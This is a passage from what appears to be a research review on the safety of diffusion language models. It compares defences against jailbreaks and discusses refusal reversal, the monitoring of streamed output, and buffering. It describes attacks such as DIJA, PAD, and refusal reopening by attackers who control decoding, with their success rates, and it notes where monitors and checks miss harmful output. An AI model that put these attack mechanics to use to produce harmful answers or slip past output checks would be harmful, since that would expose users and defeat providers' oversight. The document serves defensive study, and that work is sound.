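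One of Li and colleagues' experiments supports the first conclusion because it kept LLaDA's weights fixed and changed only the rule for committing tokens. When the model processed a disguised request, it internally assigned high probabilities to both words of refusal and words of compliance, at different positions. The usual rule favours confident predictions, so it can choose a compliant word over a slightly less confident refusal elsewhere in the answer. Adding randomness to the choice lowered the attack success rate by about 10 points but made the text less fluent.

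Sampling can therefore change how safe a model is without retraining. The safety of a diffusion model depends partly on which of its guesses the system makes permanent. Both versions in Li and colleagues' experiment used diffusion, so the result does not show that diffusion is safer than writing from left to right.

### Correction has to come before commitment

The studies fit together if a harmful guess is in a race between correction and commitment. Suppose a masked position currently has a harmful prediction. At each step, the system commits that prediction with probability $c$. If it does not, the model switches to a safe prediction with probability $r$. The chance that the harmful prediction becomes permanent is

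$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)\,r}$$

With $r$ at 30%, the chance that the system commits the prediction before revising it is 2.6% if it commits once in 128 steps on average, and 77% if it does so half the time. The corrected fragments in He and colleagues' study are guesses that the system revised before committing them. Li and colleagues, and Yamabe and Sakuma, made their planted words permanent at once, so the system had no chance to revise them.

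The usual rule gives confident predictions the highest $c$, so a confident harmful guess has the least time to change. Committing more tokens per step to save time also raises $c$. The formula is too optimistic because it treats each position separately, while the priming results show that each committed harmful token makes a refusal less likely in the rest of the answer.

Most of these tests used LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5, Dream or MMaDA (tested by Yamabe and Sakuma). All four normally keep a token once they commit it. In LLaDA2.1, Targeted Remasking and DiffusionGemma, a committed "Sure" can still be replaced until its block is finished, so the response can switch between complying and refusing for longer.

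However, more time does not guarantee a correction. In LLaDA2.1, harmful text on both sides of a token may keep any refusal word from reaching the threshold for replacing it. DiffusionGemma can also settle on an early answer.

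## Should a diffusion model reopen suspect text or lock in its refusals?

The best design would probably reopen harmful text and leave refusals alone. Reopening helps against attacks that plant words in the answer, but in two independent tests a defence that reopens text made a well-behaved model less safe. Locking in refusals avoids that problem but makes mistaken refusals permanent. So far, the lowest attack success rates come from training the model to end its answer wherever the text turns harmful.

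### DiffuGuard: randomise, audit, repair

Li and colleagues found that committing the most confident predictions favours compliant words, and that early tokens steer the rest of the answer. Their method, DiffuGuard, is designed to address both problems and needs no training.

To weaken the bias towards compliance, DiffuGuard adds randomness when it chooses which provisional predictions to commit. At step $n$ of $N$, it ranks each prediction by

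$$(1-\alpha_n)\,c_i + \alpha_n R_i, \qquad \alpha_n = \alpha_0\left(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\right)$$

where $c_i$ is the model's confidence and $R_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose $\alpha_0$ is 0.5. At the first step, "Here" with confidence 0.9 and a random draw of 0.2 scores 0.55, while "sorry" with confidence 0.7 and a draw of 0.6 scores 0.65 and goes in first. The randomness shrinks to nothing by the last step, which protects fluency.

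The other half of DiffuGuard withdraws committed tokens. It runs the model on the harmful request without the attacker's wording and compares the model's internal state with its state on the full prompt. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the system masks a random share of the first block's committed tokens again. The model then refills those positions, but it cannot put the same token back in any of them. The system repairs only the first block because later blocks tend to follow it.

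This audit has two weaknesses. A real attacker does not supply the bare request separately, so the provider must extract it from the prompt. The comparison also measures how far the attacker's wording has shifted the model, not the block's content, so if the block is a refusal, repair can exclude the words that made it one.

Across four models and six tests, average attack success fell from 47.9% to 27.8%. Adding a safety reminder to the model's instructions lowered it further, to 14.7%. Li and colleagues' results for the reminder alone average 33.1%, so the two measures worked much better together than either did alone.

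The next table shows what each half contributed, measured by attack success rate. PAD and DIJA are attacks designed for diffusion models. PAD plants fixed phrases at several points in the answer, and DIJA supplies a partly written harmful answer with blanks for the model to fill.

| Test | No defence | DiffuGuard | Without random selection | Without audit and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, PAD | 99.23% | 34.04% | 34.62% | 98.08% |
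| Dream, DIJA | 99.23% | 7.71% | 8.08% | 80.19% |
| LLaDA, PAD | 93.65% | 59.62% | 63.08% | 90.00% |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 98.65% | 51.92% | 51.92% | 98.08% |
| LLaDA, WildJailbreak | 23.95% | 21.00% | 23.95% | 21.00% |

Repair accounted for nearly all of the gain against the two attacks that plant text. It did not help on WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise the request without writing part of the answer. The gain there, about three points, came entirely from random selection.

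### When repair undoes a refusal

In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) retested DiffuGuard and got a much less favourable result. Under the DIJA attack, the HarmBench classifier labelled 82.0% of Dream's answers as successful attacks without the defence and 33.3% with it. But Llama Guard 3 flagged 80.7% of answers as unsafe without the defence and 84.0% with it. The answers' perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under another language model, rose from 11 to 537 with the defence.

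The HarmBench classifier checks whether an answer does what the attacker asked, while Llama Guard looks for unsafe content. If an answer's instructions are badly garbled, the HarmBench classifier may therefore count the attack as failed while Llama Guard still flags the answer as unsafe. If nobody could follow the instructions, the defence did prevent some harm, but by garbling the text rather than making the model refuse.

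DiffuGuard's effect on plain requests is more worrying. Without any defence, Dream refused 99.5% of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest. With DiffuGuard it refused 75.8%, and the share of harmful answers rose from zero to 23.2%. Answers that opened with a stock refusal phrase fell from 98.8% to 13.5%, as one would expect if repair had barred words such as "sorry". DiffuGuard also raised refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts from 55.5% to 64.1%.

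These failures depend on when repair starts. Dream still refused at least 99% of the unsafe prompts with two other trigger thresholds, but in those versions Yusuf and colleagues also stopped repair from overwriting the attacker's planted text. With this restriction, the DIJA attack succeeded 69.3% of the time at the threshold they used for it.

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, found a similar problem. In their JailbreakBench test, an attack that adds a fixed adversarial prefix never worked on undefended Dream but succeeded 35.4% of the time with DiffuGuard. DiffuGuard raised the average success rate of three attacks on Dream from 18.5% to 42.2%. On LLaDA, which was less safe to begin with, it lowered the average from 41.4% to 33.5%.

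The simple model of revision predicts this pattern, because revision can make a model that already starts safely only slightly safer but much less safe. However, neither retest tracked individual answers before and after repair, so neither gives a late-reversal rate.

### Reopening the prompt as well as the answer

Lee and colleagues also found evidence that a masked model may need to reopen text. They marked tokens whose internal representation looked harmful when LLaDA committed them, then checked the same positions after 32 steps. In successful jailbreaks, 80% still looked harmful, compared with 64% in failed ones. Ordinary refinement therefore leaves much of the harmful signal in place even when the model ends up refusing.

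At every step, their defence pushes the model's internal state at the masked positions towards refusal, and pushes harder when the committed text looks more harmful. After the first block, a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters checks the committed tokens. If it detects harm, the system masks the whole block and 80% of the prompt, and the model fills in the masked text.

On LLaDA, the prefix attack's success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 32.7% to 0.7%. DIJA was harder to stop, falling from 85.5% to 63.4%. Removing one component at a time shows where that smaller gain came from:

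| Defence against DIJA on LLaDA | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| Everything except masking the prompt | 82.0% |
| Everything except detection | 84.0% |
| Everything except steering | 73.5% |
| Complete defence | 63.4% |

Reopening the answer achieved very little while the attack remained in the prompt. The reset token had the same weakness against AutoDAN.

Masking the prompt may remove information the model needs to answer the user's request. In a test on Dream, raising the masked share of the prompt from 60% to 100% lowered the DIJA attack's success rate from 77.9% to 26.5%. At 100%, some of that drop probably occurs because the model is answering a different question. XSTest refusals rose only from 13.2% to 17.0%, but refusal rates don't show whether the remaining answers were relevant.

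At the chosen setting of 80%, Lee and colleagues report that both LLaDA models refused slightly more harmless prompts, while Dream refused fewer, with its XSTest rate falling from 33% to 24%. General ability held up except on school maths, where LLaDA lost accuracy. Dream's safety gain was small, with average attack success on JailbreakBench falling from 18.5% to 17.3%.

The timing of the check also matters. Against DIJA on Dream, success was 59.3% when the check came a quarter of the way through the answer and 76% at the end. With a later check, there is more text to judge but less of the answer left to redirect.

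### Steering predictions without reopening them

Yusuf and colleagues' own defence, SADDER, tries to stop harmful words before the model commits them. It uses a collection of unsafe texts to estimate which words an unsafe answer would contain, and moves the model's predictions away from those words. At position $i$, the adjusted prediction is

$$\tilde p_i = p_i + \eta\,\beta\,a_i\,(p_i - u_i)$$

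Here $p_i$ is the model's own prediction and $u_i$ is the prediction based on the unsafe texts. The factor $\beta$ grows as the current text resembles those texts more closely, and $\eta$ is a fixed strength. The switch $a_i$ is 1 if the model's internal state at that position is closer to an average harmful answer than to an average safe one, and 0 otherwise. If $\eta\beta$ is 0.4 and the switch is on, a word with probability 0.30 under $p_i$ and 0.80 under $u_i$ drops to 0.10.

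In masked models, the standard version adjusts only masked positions, so it never reopens a committed token. It helped when base models continued toxic text, lowering LLaDA's share of unsafe outputs from 38.6% to 29.4%. It barely changed jailbreak success rates against the instruction-tuned LLaDA, which went from 78.7% to 79.0% for DIJA and from 58.7% to 57.7% for PAD.

An optional version of SADDER also masks committed tokens again so the model can replace them. Reopening the most suspicious token at each step lowered the unsafe share of LLaDA's continuations from 29.4% to 28.3%, while reopening every suspicious token raised it to 30.6%. Both approaches needed nearly 50% more passes through the model. On Dream, reopening suspicious tokens was not clearly better than reopening the same number at random. These results suggest that the signal SADDER uses to find harmful words is too weak to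 justify reopening them, at least in this setting.

Duo and UDLM, like DiffusionGemma, can change any token at any step, so SADDER can act on committed text in them without remasking. With the strongest guidance, the share of unsafe continuations fell from 51.3% to about 44% on Duo and from 68.5% to about 45% on UDLM. Yusuf and colleagues did not try jailbreaks on either model.

### Committing a refusal before it fades

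*Beyond Token Positions* proposes the opposite remedy, based on the finding that in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was at some point the model's top prediction for one of the first 16 positions. The model committed such a word in only 4.1% of unsafe answers, compared with 98% of safe ones. The difference lay in how long the signal lasted before commitment, which averaged 21.3 steps in safe answers and 7.4 in unsafe ones.

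Refusal-Aware Early Commitment tries to catch the signal before it disappears. During the early steps, it adds up the probability of refusal words at each masked position near the start of the answer. It commits the likeliest refusal word if three conditions hold for three steps in a row:

- The total probability of refusal words is above a threshold.
- That total exceeds the probability of words such as "Sure" and "Here" by a set margin.
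- A refusal word is among the model's top candidates for the position.

Nothing further is needed to lock the word in, because LLaDA and Dream never change a committed token.

Committing refusal signals early lowered attack success on HarmBench's harmful requests from 28.75% to 23.25% on LLaDA and from 10% to 5.25% on Dream. On StrongREJECT, LLaDA's rate rose slightly, from 1.28% to 1.60%, which is one more harmful answer out of 313. Nearly every unsafe answer had contained a refusal signal, but committing it early prevented only about a fifth of LLaDA's failures on HarmBench, so one refusal word doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer will refuse.

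Accuracy on school maths and news classification fell by at most half a point, but those tasks seldom involve requests that sound dangerous, so they are a poor test of over-refusal. The word lists give some reason to worry about it. Dream's ten strongest "refusal" words include "really", "information", "harmful" and "Important". *Beyond Token Positions* screened out words that were common in harmless answers, but the harmless prompts were programming tasks. A legitimate answer about which household chemicals are harmful to pets could need several of the listed words.

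### Training the model to end the answer

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, train the model to stop instead of changing how it selects tokens. They take a harmful answer, mask a random set of its tokens, and teach the model to put an end-of-text marker in every gap. For safe answers, including refusals of harmful requests, the model learns to restore the original words. If $M$ is the set of masked positions, $z$ the partly masked answer and $q$ the model's prediction, the loss is

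$$-\sum_{i \in M} \log q(y_i^* \mid x, z)$$

The target $y_i^*$ is the end marker if the answer is harmful and the original token if it is safe. The masked share varies from almost none of the answer to all of it, so the model is trained to stop at any stage of generation, whatever order the tokens are filled in. Ordinary refusal training can also mask answers at random, but the words it leaves visible come from refusals, so it never trains the model to stop after harmful words have appeared.

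The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after this training.

| Attack | LLaDA before | LLaDA after | Dream before | Dream after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced opening | 69.6% | 1.9% | 64.0% | 0.0% |
| DIJA | 82.9% | 1.3% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 77.5% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| ReNeLLM | 56.5% | 16.7% | 41.5% | 9.4% |

Training on whole refusals barely affected DIJA, which still succeeded on 79.6% of requests to LLaDA. The large gain therefore came from teaching the model what to do when its answer already contains harmful text, as did the recovery training that worked for autoregressive models. ReNeLLM was again the most successful attack.

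General ability changed little. LLaDA's maths score went from 41.4 to 40.6 and its coding score from 32.6 to 35.0. Jeung and colleagues also report no false positives on XSTest, which is surprising for Dream because it refused about half of the harmless XSTest prompts in Yusuf and colleagues' tests with no added defence. The two teams may be counting different things. For example, one may count answers cut off by the end marker, and the other refusals of any kind.

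The system can also use the end marker's probability to detect harmful requests. If that probability is high enough at the first masked position in the first step, the system can stop before writing anything, which made refusals up to 19.3 times faster. The user then gets no explanation. An end marker placed halfway through an answer also doesn't remove the harmful words already there. That does no harm if the attacker wrote them, but it could matter if the model did.

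MOSA, a method by Xie, Song and Luo, instead concentrates safety training on the middle of the answer. *Beyond Token Positions* found that fixing a compliant phrase halfway through LLaDA's answer raised attack success from 1.3% to 38.3%, while fixing the same phrase at the start raised it to 93.9%. Harm can therefore enter in the middle, but protecting the middle alone would leave the more sensitive start exposed.

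### One attack, five defences

All five defences with published DIJA results were tested on LLaDA, though with different requests and judges.

| Defence | What happens to committed tokens | Extra training of the model | DIJA success before | DIJA success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuGuard | Some in the first block return to the mask | No | 98.7% | 51.9% |
| Adaptive Steering and Remasking | The first block and most of the prompt return to the mask | No | 85.5% | 63.4% |
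| SADDER | They stay | No | 78.7% | 79.0% |
| Refusal-Aware Early Commitment | They stay, and refusal words join them early | No | 40.5% | 34.0% |
| A2D | They stay, and the model ends the answer | Yes | 82.9% | 1.3% |

Early commitment is hard to compare with the other defences because, in the experiment that tested this defence, DIJA succeeded much less often even before it was applied. Either the attack was weaker in that experiment or the judge was more lenient. The table gives the result for HarmBench requests, where DIJA worked best and early commitment prevented only about a sixth of its successes. On requests from JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, DIJA succeeded less than 9% of the time even without a defence.

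A2D is the only one of the five that trains the model, so its lead doesn't show that keeping committed text is better than reopening it. A fair comparison would train a model that can reopen its text on the same examples. Still, A2D shows, as Recovery Alignment does, that a model can resist planted text without being able to remove it.

### Could revision go only one way?

A system could combine the two approaches by letting the model reopen harmful text at any time but keeping a refusal once the model has committed it. In LLaDA or Dream, this would mean adding repair and exempting refusals from it, which might have prevented much of the damage DiffuGuard did to Dream. LLaDA2.1 and DiffusionGemma can already change committed tokens, so they would need an explicit lock on refusals. No published study appears to have tested this combination.

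If the lock worked perfectly, the late-reversal rate $v$ would be zero and repeated revision could only reduce the harmful share. The lock must preserve the refusal's meaning, not just the word "sorry", because a model can write harmful instructions around a fixed apology. Someone who can tamper with the generation process may also bypass the lock.

The main cost falls on harmless requests. Let $o_t$ be the share of them that the model is refusing after $t$ steps. Suppose that at each step a helpful answer turns into a refusal with probability $w$, and a mistaken refusal turns back with probability $c$:

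$$o_{t+1} = o_t(1-c) + (1-o_t)\,w$$

With $w$ at 0.5% and $c$ at 20%, mistaken refusals settle at about 2.4%. A lock sets $c$ to zero, and the share becomes

$$o_t = 1-(1-o_0)(1-w)^t$$

When refusals can't be undone, every extra step is another chance to refuse a harmless request by mistake. For example, if 2% of harmless requests start with a refusal, 9.6% might end with one after 16 steps and 29% after 64. These rates are invented, but mistaken refusals will increase with the number of steps.

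Locking in refusals could preserve many mistaken ones. Without a defence, Dream refused 55.5% of the harmless XSTest prompts. One version of SADDER, which guided every position during the early steps, lowered that to 17.9%, so many of those refusals were avoidable. It also raised the rate of harmful answers to XSTest's unsafe prompts from zero to 6.9%. If 5 of every 100 such requests were unsafe, the change would prevent about 36 refusals of harmless requests and add about 0.35 harmful answers, a ratio of roughly 100 to 1. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the harmful answers are, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be unhelpful.

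A more selective lock would hold a refusal only when a separate check also flagged the request as harmful. If that check wrongly flagged 3% of harmless requests, the lock could add at most three percentage points to over-refusal, because the model could still revise every other refusal. However, the lock would not protect against harmful requests that the check missed, which are likely to be the best-disguised ones.

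## Can revision turn a refusal into a harmful answer?

Revision can turn a refusal into a harmful answer, but most of the known cases involve someone interfering with the text. How much this matters for safety depends on how often a model takes back a refusal without interference, and there seems to be no published rate for LLaDA2.1, DiffusionGemma or any model trained to reset.

Late reversals have three possible causes, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. In an unprompted reversal, a user sends a plain harmful request, and the model begins to refuse but ends up answering. In a prompt-induced reversal, the wording of the request causes the change. In a forced reversal, someone who controls the decoding interferes while the model is writing. A company that keeps control of its decoding mainly has to worry about the first two.

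### The missing number

The developers of diffusion models that can change committed tokens have mostly tested them on things other than harmful requests. Bie and colleagues ran LLaDA2.1 on 33 benchmarks, but the three under the heading "Agent & Alignment" test instruction following and the use of software functions, not harmful requests. NVIDIA lists an evaluation of DiffusionGemma on 15 tasks, which cover reasoning, code, languages, images and long documents but not refusals.

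The published totals for the reset token set an upper limit on how often a reset was followed by a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues' Gemma model reset on 60.6% of plain harmful requests, and 6.1% of its final answers were harmful. Even if every harmful answer followed a reset, only about one reset in ten led to one. The limit for Llama, calculated earlier, was about 3%. Both models had trained on preference pairs that penalised switching from a refusal to a harmful answer, which may have kept these numbers low.

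These limits are still too loose to settle the question. For a model that starts badly on only one harmful request in 1,000, the break-even late-reversal rate $v$ was 0.07%, and Llama's upper limit of about 1.5% is roughly 20 times that.

*Beyond Token Positions* provides the closest measurement for diffusion models. It found that LLaDA often predicts refusal words in unsafe answers but seldom commits them. Similarly, Dream predicted a refusal word in 96% of its unsafe answers and committed one in 2%. The 96% is not a reversal rate, because a provisional prediction is not yet a refusal and because the figure is a share of unsafe answers, whereas $v$ is a share of safe starts.

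A rough reversal rate for LLaDA follows from the refusal words it did commit, which appeared in 4.1% of its unsafe answers and 98% of its safe ones. If $u$ is the share of all answers that are unsafe, the unsafe share among answers containing a committed refusal word is

$$\frac{0.041\,u}{0.041\,u + 0.98\,(1-u)}$$

On HarmBench, where 28.75% of LLaDA's answers were unsafe, this gives 1.7%. On StrongREJECT, where 1.28% were unsafe, it gives about 0.05%. Both estimates assume that the 4.1% and 98% rates hold on each benchmark. LLaDA can't change a committed token, so these are refusals that it began and did not finish. Editing accounts only for reversals beyond that baseline.

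Editing gives a refusal more ways to fail. LLaDA2.1 could turn "I cannot help with that" into "I can help with that" by replacing one word, if the probability of "can" exceeded the editing threshold. With multi-block editing on, it could do this even after the block was complete. But the rest of a refusal makes "can" unlikely. A refusal is also usually short, so the model would have to replace the end-of-text markers after it with a whole harmful answer. Unprompted reversals are therefore probably rare, but only measurement can show whether they are rare enough.

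Researchers could make that measurement with existing tools. Engels and colleagues recorded DiffusionGemma's leading predictions at each of 48 steps for 800 ordinary user prompts and found that most were readable guesses at the final text. A similar record for harmful requests would show which final answers replaced an earlier refusal.

The test would need to be larger, however. If the true reversal rate is $v$, the chance of seeing no reversals in $n$ refusals is $(1-v)^n$. Seeing none in 800 refusals would rule out only rates above about 0.37%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.07% would take about 4,300 refusals without a reversal.

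### The refusal cliff

A model can also abandon a refusal without editing any text. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong et al., 2025) reports that some reasoning models seem likely to refuse through most of their reasoning, then lose that tendency just before they answer.

The researchers detected this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state. If $h_j$ is the state at token $j$ in the model's last layer, the probe's refusal score is

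$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \sigma(W^\top h_j + b)$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on 256 examples, using refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to ordinary ones. It classified more than 95% of the validation examples correctly. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

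In poorly aligned models, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models of the same family. It then fell abruptly over the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning and the answer begins. The two DeepSeek-distilled models from the Self-ReSET experiments, DS-Llama-8B and DS-Qwen-7B, showed this drop, while Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or none. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

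The probe may partly detect a dangerous subject rather than an intention to refuse, because all its refusal examples came from harmful requests and all its other examples from ordinary ones. A second experiment gives better evidence that the drop matters. Yin and colleagues identified the attention heads (components that carry information between positions) that lowered the refusal score most. Switching off 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%.

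For a more practical repair, they used the probe to choose training data. They subtracted each example's final score from its plateau score and trained on the 700 examples, out of about 40,000, with the largest drops. The table compares attack success rates after training on this set and on two larger ones.

| Safety training | Examples | DS-Llama-8B, JailbreakBench | DS-Qwen-7B, JailbreakBench | DS-Llama-8B, WildJailbreak | DS-Qwen-7B, WildJailbreak |
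|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Largest drops | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Chosen by Llama Guard | about 5,600 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Full set | about 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Training on the small set removed most of the harm and reduced general ability less than training on the full set. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, DS-Qwen-7B fell from 45.4% to 44.7% with 700 examples and to 42.9% with the full set. This supports the idea that the models could already recognise the danger and needed only a little training to act on it. But the comparison didn't include a set of 700 randomly chosen examples, so it doesn't show that choosing examples by the size of the drop made the difference.

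The refusal cliff also affects how researchers should judge revision. The simple model assumed that an unrevised answer ends as it began. Suppose instead that, without revision, safe starts turn harmful at a rate $v_0$ and harmful starts recover at a rate $r_0$. Revision then helps when

$$p(r-r_0) > (1-p)(v-v_0)$$

In the first single-revision example, the break-even $v$ was 3.7%. It rises to 4.7% if, without revision, 1% of safe starts would have turned harmful and no harmful starts would have recovered. Attributing every late reversal to revision would therefore overstate the harm it does.

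### Refusals that begin but do not finish

Some models write part of a refusal and then give the harmful answer anyway. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No Two Devils Alike*, using versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat whose safety training had been damaged by further fine-tuning. They forced each answer to begin with the first words of a real refusal. Even with forced openings of up to 50 tokens, the models still gave about half as many unsafe answers as without them. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt helped only a little.

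A similar test on diffusion models shows how much the outcome depends on safety training. *Beyond Token Positions* fixed the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help you." at different places in a 128-token answer before generation began. The table shows the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT.

| Model | No fixed refusal | At the start | A quarter of the way in | Halfway | Three quarters of the way in |
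|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, safety-trained | 1.29% | 0.32% | 0.00% | 0.64% | 1.92% |
| LLaDA, base | 86.26% | 7.67% | 35.14% | 35.46% | 41.85% |
| Dream, safety-trained | 1.92% | 0.00% | 0.32% | 1.92% | 1.92% |
| Dream, base | 66.45% | 10.86% | 35.78% | 48.56% | 60.38% |

The safety-trained models almost always completed the refusal, with at most six harmful answers out of 313. The base models often wrote harmful text around the same sentence, especially when that sentence came late in the answer. A refusal is therefore a much weaker sign of a safe answer in a model with little or damaged safety training.

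### When the prompt causes the reversal

The reset token's results against AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the prompt, may include many late reversals. At least 21.5% of Llama's answers under that attack were harmful despite a reset. Zhang and colleagues did not report what the model had discarded, so it may have replaced one harmful answer with another or thrown away a refusal.

We can't tell from the totals which of these possibilities is right. Suppose 84% of the answers started out harmful, which was AutoDAN's success rate against the comparison model, and the other 16% started out safe. The published numbers would fit whether none or all of those safe starts turned harmful, so $v$ could be anything from 0 to 100% under this attack.

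A withdrawn refusal stays in the model's context after a reset, but evidence from conversations suggests that this may not always make the second attempt safer. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how an earlier refusal affects a model's response to a later, smaller request. After refusing an unrelated request, five of the nine models complied less often, by 11.8 to 30.5 percentage points, but Opus 5 complied 16.8 points more often and Opus 4.5 complied 10.7 points more often.

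All nine models also complied more often, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, when the smaller request was a scaled-back version of the one they had refused than when the two were unrelated. In these tests, the user sent a new message between the refusal and the next answer, so the results do not measure how often a model reverses a refusal within one answer. But the effect of an earlier refusal varied between models, so developers should measure it for each model they train to reset.

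### When someone forces the reversal

Reopening a refusal is usually not enough to reverse it. In *Re-Mask and Redirect*, Singh (2026) studied attackers who control a diffusion model's decoding and can reopen refusals it has already committed to. When Singh only reopened the refusals, LLaDA usually refused again, giving harmful answers to seven of 159 HarmBench requests (4.4%). The rate reached 76.1% only when the attacker also intervened in the text.

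The 4.4% doesn't measure how often a model would reverse its own refusals unprompted, because some of those seven answers might have been harmful without any interference, and a model that edits its own text would not reopen every refusal. If it reopened 20% of them, and 4.4% of those became harmful, $v$ would be about 0.9%. Even that rate could outweigh the benefits of revision in a model that rarely begins a harmful answer.

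Singh's results also suggest that leaving a refusal in place helps prevent harmful answers. When the outsider intervened in the text without reopening the refusal, only 5.7% of answers were harmful. A2D, the training method that did best against DIJA, raised the full attack's success rate from 76.1% to 89.9%. Singh attributes this to A2D teaching the model to stop silently, which leaves no written refusal to conflict with the attack. Refusals of requests about chemical and biological harm were the hardest to reverse, at 42.1%, perhaps because models get more safety training on those subjects.

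DiffusionGemma can also write a refusal and then answer anyway. In one example from a small informal test, outside testers interfered with its text early on and then left it free to change every word. The model began to refuse within a few steps but went on to answer the harmful question. The testers picked this example by hand, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Because the refusal stayed in the text, stopping the model from deleting refusals would not have prevented the harmful answer.

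### How a system could prevent late reversals

A late reversal has to pass several stages, and a safeguard can act at each one. Let $a$ be the chance that the system reopens a refusal, $b$ the chance that the new text is harmful, and $m$ the chance that a final check misses the harm. Then

$$v = a \times b \times m$$

when each probability applies to the cases that got through the previous stage. If $a$ is 20%, $b$ is 5% and $m$ is 20%, $v$ is 0.2%. A disguised prompt could raise both $b$ and $m$, so measurements on plain requests may make the combination look too safe.

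**Asymmetric permissions** lower $a$ by making refusals harder to change than other text. LLaDA2.1 could keep its usual editing threshold of 0.5 but require a probability of 0.95 to replace part of a refusal. To also reopen text that looks harmful, the system would need a more accurate signal of harm than Yusuf and colleagues' SADDER had.

**Protected tokens** are the stricter version, which locks refusals completely. Yao notes that LLaDA2.1's editing step already skips any prompt tokens in the current block, and a developer could extend that exemption to committed refusals.

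DiffusionGemma would need an extra precaution because it passes a record of its earlier predictions into each new step. CoDA, the system in *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), enforces rules on the model's output by suppressing forbidden continuations at the positions a rule covers. It does this at every step before the model records its predictions, so the forbidden ones don't carry over to the next step. A lock on refusals could suppress harmful alternatives at the same point, so that they could not build up across steps while the refusal's words stay fixed.

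A lock would probably also have to act early. In *Beyond Token Positions*, committing "sorry" or "can't" during the first few steps made the base models safer, but the benefit faded after about step 8. By then, the model may have committed enough other text to continue with a harmful answer.

**A final check** lets the model take back a refusal but inspects the new answer before the user gets it. If the answer is harmful, the system restores the refusal. Unlike a complete lock, this lets the model correct a mistaken refusal of a harmless request. It also adds little computation if reversals are rare, because the check only needs to run when the model replaces a refusal with something else.

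In the earlier example of repeated revision with $r$ at 30% and $v$ at 1%, the long-run share of harmful answers was 3.2%. A check that catches 90% of harmful reversals would lower $v$ to 0.1% and the long-run share to about 0.3%. If the check also wrongly blocked 10% of the corrections to mistaken refusals, over-refusal would settle at about 2.7% instead of 2.4%. A complete lock raised over-refusal to 29% after 64 steps.

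The benefit shrinks quickly if the check is poor. Llama Guard 3 caught only about one in six of the harmful answers that PAIR's disguised prompts drew from Llama. At that rate, the long-run share of harmful answers would fall only from 3.2% to 2.7%. The check should therefore judge the new answer against the request's underlying meaning, which a disguised prompt is designed to hide.

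## What can users and monitors see of text that was taken back?

Users can see withdrawn text if the system sends it to them before the model takes it back. Monitors, the people or programs that check a model's output for misuse, can see it only if the provider keeps it. Most chat services stream their answers, showing each piece as the model writes it, so a reset doesn't protect anyone if the user has already read the dangerous instructions.

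### How much text to hold back

A provider can hold back the whole answer until a check is complete, hold back only the latest stretch, or show everything immediately and remove it later if necessary. Suppose a harmful passage has $h$ tokens, the system detects it $d$ tokens after it ends, and the interface always holds back the latest $B$ tokens. The number of harmful tokens the user has already received is

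$$\min\big(h,\ \max(0,\ h+d-B)\big)$$

For the 20-token sentence about older workers in the earlier team guide, this gives:

| Text held back | Detected at once | Detected 30 tokens later | Detected 100 tokens later | Detected 300 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 tokens | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 256 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| The whole answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

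The buffer releases its oldest text first, so if detection is late, the harmful sentence gets out before the harmless text that follows it. Faster detection therefore allows a shorter buffer. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that checks each token as the model writes it and can stop the answer midway. Its training data contain 29,000 prompt-response pairs labeled token by token.

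A short buffer suits partial backtracking better than a full reset. If a model resets after 420 tokens, most of the good text it discards is already on the screen, and the user sees the answer start again. DiffusionGemma has a built-in buffer because it generates text in 256-token canvases and can revise each one until it releases it. But it releases a bad sentence at the end of a canvas before writing any later text that might reveal the problem.

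### What deployed services do

Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a page in its Azure OpenAI documentation, describes two of these options. By default, the service checks text in chunks before releasing it. With the optional asynchronous filter, it sends every token immediately and checks the text afterwards. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of a violation. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 250 tokens, enough for a short set of instructions.

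When Microsoft (2023) announced the asynchronous filter, only approved customers could use it. According to the current documentation, all customers can now use it, but Microsoft recommends the default mode for uses such as public chatbots in regulated industries. Microsoft tells developers who use the asynchronous filter to make their apps remove flagged text from the screen. That helps an ordinary reader, but someone who writes a program to collect harmful answers can skip this step. Under Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, customers also have no copyright coverage for protected text that the asynchronous filter flags late, even if their app then removes it.

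According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may hold back the whole answer when a user appears to be violating its policies. Streaming begins if the answer passes a check, and if it fails, the user receives no tokens. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes similar delays for some requests in those two fields. The longest waits are therefore limited to cases where the share of harmful starts $p$ is probably highest.

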